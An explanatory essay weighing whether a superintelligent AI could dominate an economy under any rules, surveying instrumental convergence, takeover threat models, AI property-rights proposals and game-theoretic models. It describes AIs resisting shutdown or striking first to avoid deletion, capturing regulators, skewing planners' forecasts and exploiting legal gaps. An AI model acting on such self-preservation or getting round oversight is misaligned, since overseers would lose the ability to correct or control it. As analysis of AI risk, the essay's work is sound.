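# Could a superintelligent AI dominate an economy under any set of rules?

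## What it would mean for an AI to dominate an economy

A superintelligent AI would be far more capable than any person or institution, and it would dominate an economy if it gained control over how everyone else makes a living. Whether laws, markets, plans or some other arrangement could prevent this is a question in both economics and the study of AI risk. Some people think no arrangement could. Others expect incentives, physical limits or rival machines to restrain the AI.

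Suppose an AI agent enters an economy with modest funds, say $100,000. It trades, invents and negotiates better than any person or organization, and it reads the law more closely than any lawyer. It reinvests what it earns. Could any rules stop it from ending up in charge?

A much milder version of this agent is already a goal of the AI industry. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite an instruction that the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023: make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. Nine tenfold increases in a row would turn $100,000 into $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, though the second could be harder to achieve than the first.

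### AGI, superintelligence and agents

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ on which people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median human on most cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A single AI at either level would be one more competent participant in the economy, remarkable mainly because its owner could copy it.

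A superintelligence does far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy, persuasion and invention. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar by comparing it with organisations. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they can't win by building a superintelligence of their own. The comparison suits an economic question because the agent would compete with corporations and ministries more often than with individuals. One superintelligence might also consist of millions of copies running in parallel. These count as one agent only if they share a goal, since copies that developed different goals would be rivals.

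An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out actions over time, such as trading, hiring or signing contracts. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term, but sorted the properties that researchers associate with agents into five groups: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, which is consistency across memory, context and intent. The agent in the opening question has all five to a high degree. Present systems often lack temporal coherence. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) described an AI that secured permits for outdoor seating at a Stockholm café and advertised for staff, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. A member of the team behind the trial attributed the glove order to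 limited memory, because the model had no record of old orders once they dropped out of the text it could process. In about a month the café took $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

OpenAI's definition, which Lassiter and Bent quote, adds that agents accomplish tasks "on your behalf". That phrase bears on who would dominate the economy. If a superintelligence served its owner faithfully, any power it won would belong to the owner, and the problem would be the old one of powerful people, now with a new tool. The harder case is an AI with goals that nobody intended. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI's objective to writing a contract, because designers cannot spell out every contingency and so cannot be sure what the trained agent is pursuing.

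For now, the law ties every AI agent to a person or company. In San Francisco, the startup Andon Labs, which also ran the Stockholm trial, leased a shop for three years and put an AI named Luna in charge. It gave Luna $100,000 to spend, a payment card, internet access and instructions to run the shop profitably. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, but the lab is the workers' legal employer, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

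### Rules and domination

Rules are the laws, procedures, and market or planning arrangements that determine who may own, trade, produce and decide what, together with their enforcement. Enforcement is included because an unenforced law doesn't restrain anyone. By this definition, even the freest market has rules. Hadfield and Koh point out that voluntary trade depends on property, contract and agency law, and that firms exist only because corporate law creates them.

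Rules also determine who may take part in an economy. In ancient Athens, a person needed citizenship to own land or to enforce a contract in court. AI agents have no comparable standing today, and Hadfield and Koh see two ways the law could accommodate them. A state could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for its actions. Or it could treat agents somewhat like corporations, with assets in their own names that a court could seize. The second option would let an AI accumulate wealth directly, but even under the first, an AI could control wealth that someone else formally owned.

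An agent dominates an economy if it can set the terms on which everyone else produces, trades and lives, in a way they cannot undo. A wartime government that rations food, fixes prices and directs labour does not dominate the economy in this sense if people can vote it out of office.

A high market share falls well short of dominating an economy. A company that sells nine-tenths of a country's cement sets the terms only for cement, and even then builders can import it, a rival can open a new plant, and a competition authority can break the company up. Great wealth comes closer, but even a trillion dollars depends on courts to recognise the title, banks to honour the transfers and a legislature not to tax it away. Control can also exist without wealth. An official who runs a rationing system, for example, may own very little.

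Job losses are a separate matter from dominance. AI systems could take over most paid work while their ownership stayed spread across millions of shareholders and pension savers. Many people might be poorer, but no one would control the economy. An agent could also dominate an economy in which everybody had a job, if it decided which jobs existed.

### Three routes to domination

An AI might come to dominate an economy by following its rules, breaking them or getting them rewritten.

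Winning within the rules means succeeding lawfully. A grocer who buys more shrewdly than the shop across the street, wastes less and opens earlier may drive that shop out of business without breaking any law. The agent in the opening question would do this in many trades at once. Bargaining offers a faint present-day analogue. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites preliminary evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Exploiting loopholes also counts as winning within the rules, because a scheme that obeys the letter of a tax law but defeats its purpose is lawful until the legislature amends the law.

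Evading the rules means breaking them and going either undetected or unpunished. For example, a café owner might take payment in cash and leave it out of the books. Deterring this requires both an inspector who can find the missing cash and a fine at least as large as the tax saved. AI agents can make punishment harder because, as Hadfield and Koh note, few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. A court might therefore establish exactly what an agent had done and still struggle to find anyone to penalise.

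Changing the rules means gaining control over the people who make or enforce them. A property developer pays for a councillor's election campaign, and the councillor later votes to rezone the developer's farmland for housing. Each step may be legal where it happens. Unlike the grocer, the developer ends up operating under rules the developer chose. An agent might gain the same control without money, by persuasion or by becoming indispensable to the office that drafts regulations.

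These routes can reinforce one another. Lawful profits pay for lobbying, and a friendly regulator overlooks breaches. Restricting one route can also make another more attractive. For example, a strict licensing office limits what an agent may lawfully do, but it also concentrates power in a single office, which makes that office worth capturing.

### Four systems of rules

Four kinds of economy cover most of the range between leaving such an agent alone and building the whole system around it.

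In a lightly regulated market the state protects property, enforces contracts, punishes theft and fraud, and leaves the rest to buyers and sellers. Other participants limit any one firm's power because they can refuse a bad offer, copy a good product or undercut a high price. The difficulty of running a very large organisation has also limited it, and economists since the 1930s have used this difficulty to explain why one firm does not absorb all the others. Hadfield and Koh suspect that only humans face this obstacle, because AI agents can share information almost instantly and their designers can, in principle, train them not to shirk.

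A regulated and taxed market adds competition law, progressive taxes, licences, disclosure duties and approval before sale. For AI, Hadfield and Koh suggest an equivalent of occupational licensing that would require an agent to have particular training before it could work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. The agent might also have to trade on approved platforms where officials could monitor it. Much depends on whether those officials notice what the agent is doing, understand it and are willing to act.

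Under a central plan, a public body decides what the economy produces, who produces it and who receives it. Private fortunes do not build up, so the agent's $100,000 could buy very little. The agent would have to gain influence as the system that forecasts demand, computes the plan or advises the planners. The planners would keep the formal authority, but it might mean little once they can no longer check the calculations.

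A mechanism is a set of rules, such as an auction or a voting procedure, that turns what participants report or do into an outcome. Its designers choose the rules so that participants pursuing their own interests still produce the result the designers want. Tomašev and colleagues sketch such markets for AI agents. In one example, two assistants try to book the same holiday lodging for two clients. Each bids according to how much its client cares about the booking. The one that gives way receives virtual currency as compensation, which it can spend later on something its client wants more. They also consider a barrier between the agents' markets and the human economy, so that a crash in one would not spread to the other. They concede that the barrier could never be complete, since a fully sealed market would be useless to everyone outside it.

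Actual economies mix these systems. A country may leave its restaurants largely alone, regulate its banks, plan its hospitals and auction its radio frequencies.

### Two readings of "any set of rules"

The phrase "any set of rules" is ambiguous, and people may not notice that they interpret it differently. If it means any rules imaginable, the answer is no, because a ban on AI agents that everyone obeys and the authorities enforce perfectly would leave no agent in the economy to dominate it. Such a ban works by definition, so the example doesn't show whether anyone could bring it about.

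"Any set of rules" may instead mean any rules that people could write, agree on and enforce. This is the reading worth debating, and under it the same ban looks much less secure. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents from its own site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), while other retailers set different limits. But an agent blocked by one retailer can still shop at others that allow it. Tomašev and colleagues describe the separation between agents and the human economy as a collective property that results from many people's choices and that no single party controls. A ban across a whole economy would need agreement among parties who could each profit from an exception.

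The pessimistic answer can also be made true by definition. If "superintelligent" meant "able to get around any obstacle", no rules could hold, and again nobody would have learned anything. But Genewein and colleagues write that a system could far exceed human intelligence without being omniscient or omnipotent, because physics and the mathematics of computation limit what any intelligence can do.

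A single workable set of rules would refute the claim that no rules could prevent a superintelligent AI from dominating an economy. Such rules would be hard to achieve, since the people drafting and enforcing them would be less capable than the AI. Timing also matters, because a legislature that acts before such an AI exists has only ordinary lobbies to contend with, while one that acts afterwards may be relying on the AI for advice.

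### AI agents in commerce in late 2026

No AI agent now in business resembles the one in the opening question. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed only about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday 2026, although more than half of shoppers used AI. That autumn Visa sent 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). OpenAI's new Wallet lets agents pay within limits that the customer sets. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts "AI-driven commerce", evidently a far broader category than orders placed by agents, at about 3% of US online sales in 2026 and forecasts 15% by 2030. Luna, an AI that runs a San Francisco store, had $60,000 of its $100,000 left by September,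 and people still had to approve its decisions, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Such results can change quickly. The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lost money in its first phase, when staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. Newer models and tools then made the shop profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Shopkeeping is also a poor guide to what AI can do elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent results a proof about the equations of fluid flow and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

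## The case that no set of rules could hold

The case for pessimism starts from what an AI would have reason to do, whatever its makers intended. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the first part of it in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended it in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California gave it its bluntest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). These writers worry about human survival more than about economics, but their claims carry over. Applied to an economy, they make an argument with five premises:

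1. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain resources.
2. Every economic system allocates control over resources through some procedure, such as prices, plans, votes or court rulings.
3. Every such procedure runs on information and judgement, which a more capable agent can shape.
4. When less capable minds write rules, they leave gaps that they cannot foresee.
5. A large enough lead can become permanent.

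If all five premises are true, a superintelligence has a reason to seek control of the economy under any rules, and a way to gain and keep it. Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, because every economy needs some procedure for deciding who gets goods such as steel, even if that procedure is a lottery. The other four need support.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. The paper's example is a chess-playing robot programmed only to win games. It still has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire computers, because extra computing power would improve its moves.

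Bostrom (2012) split the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will still pursue similar intermediate ones. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares such agents to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom have to stop for fuel. On this view, an AI could ruin people simply because it was indifferent to them.

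LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists very general resources (time, space, matter and free energy) that an AI could turn into hardware, backups and protection. In an economy, money buys most of these. The standard economic model makes much the same prediction about people. As Naudé (2022) notes in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a consumer who maximises expected utility will pursue money as an intermediate goal.

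An AI can have a reason to gain resources without having a reason to seize them. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in *Instrumental Convergence?*, Bostrom writes that an AI whose only goal is calculating the digits of pi would have a reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited physical resources. In other situations, the AI might lose more than it gained by taking more. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, suggests that criminal systems might agree to add respect for the law to their goals to avoid imprisonment. But the same page predicts that AI systems will copy themselves and spread the copies out, so that losing one matters less. Imprisoning one copy would do little to deter an AI with copies in thirty countries. The first premise therefore predicts lawbreaking only from an AI that is hard to punish, and something closer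 to ordinary commercial ambition from one that courts can hurt.

### Shaping judgements and finding gaps

*Superintelligence* lists six abilities that Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI good enough at improving itself could use that ability to acquire the others. Markets openly reward productivity and, where there are patents, research. Manipulation and hacking matter because economic procedures depend on beliefs. A price reflects what buyers believe about a product, and a court ruling reflects what a judge believes about the evidence. An agent that can influence those beliefs can influence the outcome while leaving the procedure formally intact.

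Rules often have gaps even when no AI is involved. In 1696 the English Parliament taxed houses by their number of windows, and householders bricked windows up to avoid the tax. Parliament might have foreseen this, but a much more capable agent could also find schemes that legislators have no concepts for, just as nobody drafting company law in 1850 could have provided for software.

However, legislators can amend a law once they notice the gap. A gap is fatal only if the agent gains more through it than it loses when the authorities close it, or gains enough to stop them from closing it. The fourth premise is therefore easy to believe about rules in general, but much harder to use to predict that a particular set of rules will fail.

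### The argument in four kinds of economy

In a lightly regulated market, the agent needs no loophole to gain control, because the allocation procedure is meant to give control to whoever buys and sells best. Suppose a baker sells an oven to the agent at a price that suits them both. Neither has done anything wrong. After enough such deals, the agent owns most of the ovens, and the state has still kept its only promise, which was to enforce contracts. This outcome depends on the agent's profits continuing to compound, which the five premises do not establish.

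In a regulated and taxed market, the rules are meant to prevent that outcome, so the argument depends on gaps in them. It holds that each new rule blocks a scheme officials already understand, and the agent can switch to another. If a competition authority reviews only mergers above a certain size, the agent buys a hundred small firms one at a time. If officials start counting purchases by the same owner, it stops buying firms and sells every firm in the industry the same pricing advice.

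Under a central plan the agent has nothing to buy, so the argument relies on the premise about information and judgement. For example, an AI might prepare three plans for dividing next year's copper between power stations and hospitals. Every figure is defensible, but all three plans include a large new data centre, because the AI chose forecasts under which the country needs one. The planners then choose freely among the three. They could ask for a fourth, but they would need some independent reason to suspect the forecasts.

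The designers of a mechanism such as an auction can sometimes prove that honesty is each participant's best move, which seems to make such mechanisms the hardest case for the view that no rules could hold. But the proof covers only the moves in the designers' model, so it can leave gaps in the rules. An auction that gives bidders no reason to bid falsely may still fail if one agent bids under twenty names or pays the others not to bid.

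### How a lead could become permanent

None of this amounts to domination yet, because it only counts as domination if people cannot undo it. The missing step is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other capabilities large enough for complete world domination. An agent could use such a lead to create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A world government would also count as a singleton, but Naudé uses the word more narrowly, for one superintelligence that dominates the planet.

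An AI could dominate one country's economy without becoming a singleton. Other countries might then impose an embargo, shelter exiles or cut off the supply of chips. The AI's control would be secure only if it had a worldwide advantage or the rest of the world did not care.

Bostrom argues that whether one project could dominate depends largely on how fast AI improves. If an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project will probably have no close competitor. If this takes years, several projects may advance together. Even a large lead may not be used to rule the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not impose a world government. Bostrom's explanation is that human organisations disagree internally, fear risk and hesitate, and that an AI with one goal might do much less of this. That is plausible,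 but only if all the AI's copies keep the same goal.

### Whether an AI would uphold human law

In another part of their supplement, *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two AIs could agree on what belonged to each of them without granting people anything. They are responding to the hope that AIs would need property rights for their own dealings and would therefore keep the law that protects everyone else's. They compare AIs taking from people to a farmer taking eggs from a hen, which does not give the farmer a reputation among other farmers as a thief. The AIs might also have ways to trust each other that people could not share, such as inspecting one another's minds or jointly building a third AI to represent them both.

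To show how unstable human ownership would be, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city in which mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board marked with options, and the human residents must obey. Nobody can say when or how the arrangement would end, but it is easy to predict that the people would soon hold nearly all the power.

Mice did not write that city's laws or train its residents from birth. People would do both with AI, so the comparison applies only if the training fails. Capable people have also long looked after property for the helpless. Trustees manage fortunes for small children, and most do not steal them. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that other adults enforce the law of trusts. If only AIs were able to check an AI, people would have to hope that the checkers cared.

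People might offer a weak AI more computing power in return for good behaviour once it was strong. *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?* argues that this bargain would not help either, because people cannot tell an AI that will keep the deal from one that will break it. They would treat both alike, so the AI gains nothing by being honest. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* suggests that training an AI to keep its word might instead give it an odd preference that grew out of promise-keeping but no longer serves it, much as the human taste for ice cream no longer serves reproductive fitness. The argument against bargaining assumes that people remain unable to read an AI's intentions. A reliable test of sincerity would restore the incentive to be honest, at least until the AI could beat the test.

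In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky also denies that comparative advantage makes trading with people more profitable than taking their land or sunlight.

### The chess analogy

Critics often ask exactly how an AI would get around a wealth tax or a licensing board, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is asking for too much. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. An ordinary player can easily predict that Stockfish will win, but cannot predict its moves, since doing so would take equal skill. Similarly, someone might be confident that an AI would come to dominate an economy without knowing how.

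Chess also suggests that pooling human talent may not help much. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program, would beat all the world's grandmasters working together with a day for each move, and its author would bet their life savings on it. Chess engines easily beat people in ordinary games despite having blind spots, so an AI with strange weaknesses might still dominate an economy. A comment on *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes chess puzzles hundreds of moves deep that people can solve and engines cannot, because each move is forced and a person can see where the sequence leads.

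But confidence in Stockfish comes from an enormous record of games between engines and people, and nobody has watched a superintelligence compete in an economy. The analogy explains how a person could know the result without knowing the moves, but it gives no reason to think that anyone knows the result in the economic case.

How much intelligence helps also depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, anyone who learns a few simple rules can always force a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better against that person than a bright child could. Some economic procedures work like this. If a city allots flats by an honest lottery with one ticket each, intelligence does not improve anyone's chances. If everybody receives the same bread ration and nobody can resell it, a shrewd shopper gets no more than a careless one. Skill still matters, however, in deciding how many flats to build and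 how large the ration should be.

### Chess with a missing piece

Odds chess is a closer match for regulation, because its rules handicap the stronger player, who starts without one or more pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses a neural network to evaluate positions, has versions built for odds games. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on two home computers, and by December 2025 they had played more than a million games online.

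In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the chess engine Leela, which started each game without one of its knights. He won six games, drew two and lost two. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, faced a version with a network trained specially for games with such handicaps. The handicap was the same but the engine had improved, and Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the specialised network won 14 of 18 games and lost two in an unofficial match against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player and 10 extra seconds a move.

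Human players do much better when they have longer to think. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight games against the chess engine Leela at knight odds in January 2025, with an hour for each game and 30 extra seconds a move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a score of 4–3 to Benjamin with one game left, which meant he could no longer lose the match. At rook odds, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against members of the world's top 50 in blitz games, most of which allowed three minutes per player and two extra seconds a move. At a slow event in Jerusalem in November 2025, 17 much weaker players had 90 minutes each, and Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

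Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the difference between those two rook-odds performances at about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of roughly 76%. It estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when giving rook odds, and with one rated about 2600, strong grandmaster level, when giving knight odds. These estimates rest on few games, and many of the Jerusalem players were juniors, probably stronger than their ratings.

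In the most extreme recent test, Leela played without its queen against opponents missing only a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore it over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters still fell well short. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, eventually won the challenge, beating Leela 20–14 after a losing first day.

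Leela wins these games by setting problems that people get wrong. Against perfect play, a side without its queen would lose. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum discussion, one poster describes the bot as choosing the trickiest move over the strongest and avoiding exchanges of pieces. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that, with the engine's earlier search method, looking at more positions before each move improved its odds play only up to a point, around 800 positions at queen odds. Beyond that, its style came to resemble that of ordinary top engines, which are worse at odds chess. A new search method described in the paper added about 150 rating points against people online.

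In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer chrisw (2026) objected that blitz proves nothing because anyone blunders at that speed, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed in the thread that the bots would perform several hundred points worse in long games. This is a fair criticism of the queen results as a measure of chess strength, but it matters less for an economy, where people often have to decide quickly.

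The games support both sides of the argument about rules. A handicap can hold against a vastly stronger player, since Leela can't undo the removal of its queen. But a handicap that is more than sufficient in theory may fail in practice. In Jerusalem, no player who started a rook ahead beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with scores of 90 to 92%. An official with strong legal powers over an AI might likewise need to use them almost without error. The effect of thinking time also suggests that a compulsory waiting period would be worth having. A regulator who must answer a trading agent within seconds is in the position of a blitz player, and a waiting period would allow more time to think, as players had in Jerusalem.

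### Moves that nobody listed

Defenders of the thesis can reply that rules constrain a stronger player more reliably in odds chess than they would in an economy. The chess server rejects every illegal move, and each game starts from the same position. In an economy, an agent that starts at a disadvantage could borrow what it lacks, offer its rival a job or persuade a regulator that the rival's advantage was never allowed. An agent that wins one contract also begins the next negotiation richer. Even in noughts and crosses, where correct play guarantees at least a draw, a player could be talked into resigning.

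Naudé drew nearly the opposite conclusion about AI in November 2022, describing existential risk from it as still science fiction. Naudé argued that the AI systems of the time choose the best of the outcomes that someone has specified for them, in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, and so pose little threat outside it. That argument is weaker now, because the shopkeeping agents of 2026, though they make many mistakes, hire staff and apply for permits in situations that nobody listed for them in advance.

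Still, the reply about unlisted moves weakens the chess analogy. People can predict that Stockfish will win because chess has fixed rules and a long record of games. The more an economy differs from chess, the less the analogy shows about who would win in it. The weaker side in an economy also has unlisted moves. Unlike a losing chess player, a legislature can add a rule partway through. It can also ask a different AI for advice or cut the power to a data centre.

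### Which premises the opponents deny

The argument needs all five premises, so refuting any one of them defeats it, although its conclusion might still be true for another reason.

People who trust incentives mostly accept that an AI would have a use for resources, but they deny that taking control is the best way to get them. The blogger guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if AIs violently expropriated people, every AI would have to wonder whether it was next, and that this fear would protect human owners. Yudkowsky and Soares's hen example is a direct answer to that claim, so the two sides disagree about whether AIs would regard human property as the same kind of thing as their own.

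Those who point to physical and organisational limits dispute the premise about information and judgement. They accept that a superintelligence could outthink any planner or trader, but doubt that this would be enough to dominate an economy when factories take years to build and experiments take time to run.

Others expect many AIs of similar ability, so they deny that one agent's lead would become permanent. The newsletter Understanding AI predicts a "pluralistic and competitive economy" much like the present one, with no single AI in control. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to tell whether one dominant AI would emerge, but they do not think people would be safe among several, because the AIs might merge or build a common successor.

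People who design rules and people who expect those rules to be broken disagree about the premise about gaps. A designer can accept that every large body of law has loopholes but still think that a narrow mechanism might have none that matter, or that officials could close each loophole before an agent gained much from it.

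## The case that incentives would restrain a far stronger agent

Economists are used to agents who don't care about one another and still don't rob each other. A baker who dislikes every customer may still sell them good bread for decades. Several economists and lawyers think a superintelligence could behave the same way, even if nobody intended its goals, because robbing people might leave it worse off than trading with them.

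### Shared law instead of shared values

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked a class of undergraduates what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted robots that were weak, short, stupid and easily killed. Experts at a workshop around the same time would accept very capable robots, provided the robots had the right values. Hanson argued in *Prefer law to values* that both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. People who have to move abroad ask what things cost, whether anyone will rob them and, unless they are retired, whether they can find work. They don't usually study what the locals tell pollsters about their values.

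Hanson argued that once machines far surpass people, people will be in the retiree's position. They will have few skills to sell but will own property, and even a small holding in an enormously rich economy could pay for a comfortable life. This works only if the AIs respect human property. Hanson hopes that AIs will need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same law will cover people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson says people do have things to fear from robots, and recommends that the two live intermingled under shared institutions, so that many natural alliances include both people and robots.

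Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of the farmer and the hen to argue that AIs would not need to include people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post that develops Hanson's claim, gives a reason they might need to. Law works when a very large group commits in advance to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to loot a minority must then win over agents who hold most of the power, and each agent they approach may report them. Even an agent that could safely join might hesitate because, as guive argued, it could be next.

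Suppose AIs own twenty times as much as people do. Taking all human property and sharing it out would make the average AI 5% richer. The robbery would be a bad bargain if it also gave each AI a 10% chance of losing everything in a later round, but a good one if that chance were only 1%. The result therefore depends on whether AIs regard people as a special case. According to the post, a sharp line between humans and AIs would make looting easier, because the AIs could all see whom to rob and where the robbing would stop. Separate laws for people and AIs would create such a line, while a mixture of people, hybrids and many kinds of AI would make it less clear.

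The post also concedes that human history is poor evidence here. People pity one another and follow the crowd, so nobody knows how much of the peace is due to law. Even sociopaths live among neighbours who mostly aren't sociopaths. Hanson's argument also needs many powerful AIs, none of them dominant. It fails if one agent is more powerful than everybody else combined, since that agent doesn't need to recruit a majority.

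### Property and contract rights for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies a similar idea to law, proposing that advanced AIs be allowed to own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as corporations can. Currently, an owner who finds that an AI has unwanted goals will delete or retrain it, so an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Threatening it with penalties does little to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

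One model of conflict between people and AIs is a game in which each side chooses whether to attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty against attacking would not solve it, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce the treaty.

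Salib and Goldstein's solution is a long series of small trades, such as computing time for a vaccine, that courts can enforce one by one. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than present ones, and write that including it would generally only mean more trades.

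That holds only if the AI is patient enough. A discount factor, δ, measures from 0 to 1 how much an agent values a gain next period compared with the same gain now. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. A less patient AI would attack however long the trading could continue. The patience this requires depends on the pace of trade. With one trade a day, the AI has to value a gain next year about 80% as much as the same gain this year, but with one trade a year, hardly any agent would be patient enough.

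Patient agents could also still attack each other, since each side will attack if it expects the other to. Legal rights would help by showing publicly that people intend to trade.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But nobody in those studies was vastly more capable than everyone else.

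Another of their examples shows the effect of unequal strength. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. If the AI would instead win 99 wars in 100, it could expect 79.2% from fighting and people could expect 0.8%. Both could still gain from peace, but the AI would refuse any division that gave it less than 79.2%, and it could press for nearly all of the remainder, so people might have peace only on the AI's terms.

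Salib and Goldstein aim their proposal at moderately powerful AIs. They accept that an AI that could win a conflict with humans at almost no loss to itself would have no reason to cooperate, with or without rights. An AI could use its lawful earnings to become that powerful, so they would deny it any right to copy or improve itself or to keep its workings private. They would also attach duties to its property. Fines can deter an AI that has money to lose.

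Others disagree about how far the rights should go. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should have inalienable ownership of the computers it needs and of its own weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. It argues that AIs would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because it would protect them from each other. But such a right would make it hard to lawfully shut down a dangerous AI. To address this, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes that courts use due process and weigh competing rights, as they do for people. It adds that an AI may be less willing to cooperate with people who can delete it at will.

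### An AI that needs zinc

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers much stronger AIs in four games, in which people have progressively fewer defences. In each game, a superintelligence wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. The AI gives no weight to people's welfare.

People begin with a government that can punish theft. The AI decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people decide whether to punish it. Buying gives the AI a payoff of E. Stealing without punishment gives it S, which is higher because the zinc is free. If people punish the theft, they take the zinc back and impose a fine or cut off electricity, computing or internet access, which leaves the AI with a loss of P. The AI therefore ranks the outcomes S > E > −P.

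People do best when the AI buys zinc instead of stealing it. An unpunished theft costs them H, while recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs them C, so they will punish only if C is smaller than H. The AI can work this out in advance, so it buys when C is smaller than H and steals when C is larger. If C is 20, for example, the AI won't commit a theft that would cost people 60, but it will commit one that would cost them 15.

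Thompson compares the tolerated thefts to the petty crime that every society puts up with. The comparison somewhat understates the harm from an agent that can steal in many places at once. If people lose 15 to each theft, they lose 15,000 to a thousand thefts, even though no single theft was worth punishing. A government might deter small thefts by punishing them at a loss until it had a reputation for doing so, but building a reputation takes repeated encounters, and this game has only one. All of this also assumes that officials can detect the theft.

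In the next game, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories, and people can move part of their production between territories. The game repeats forever. In each period the AI can buy zinc (payoff E), seize all of it (S), or seize a moderate amount (T). If it seizes everything, people leave, and it gets only a small amount, s, in each later period. Thompson ranks these payoffs S > T > s > E, so the AI never buys.

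People lose H if the AI seizes their property, a smaller amount, h, if it only skims, and f per period if they move and live under a rival. The rival also steals, but it takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc. Because f is larger than h but smaller than H, people stay if the AI only skims but will carry out a threat to leave after a seizure. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

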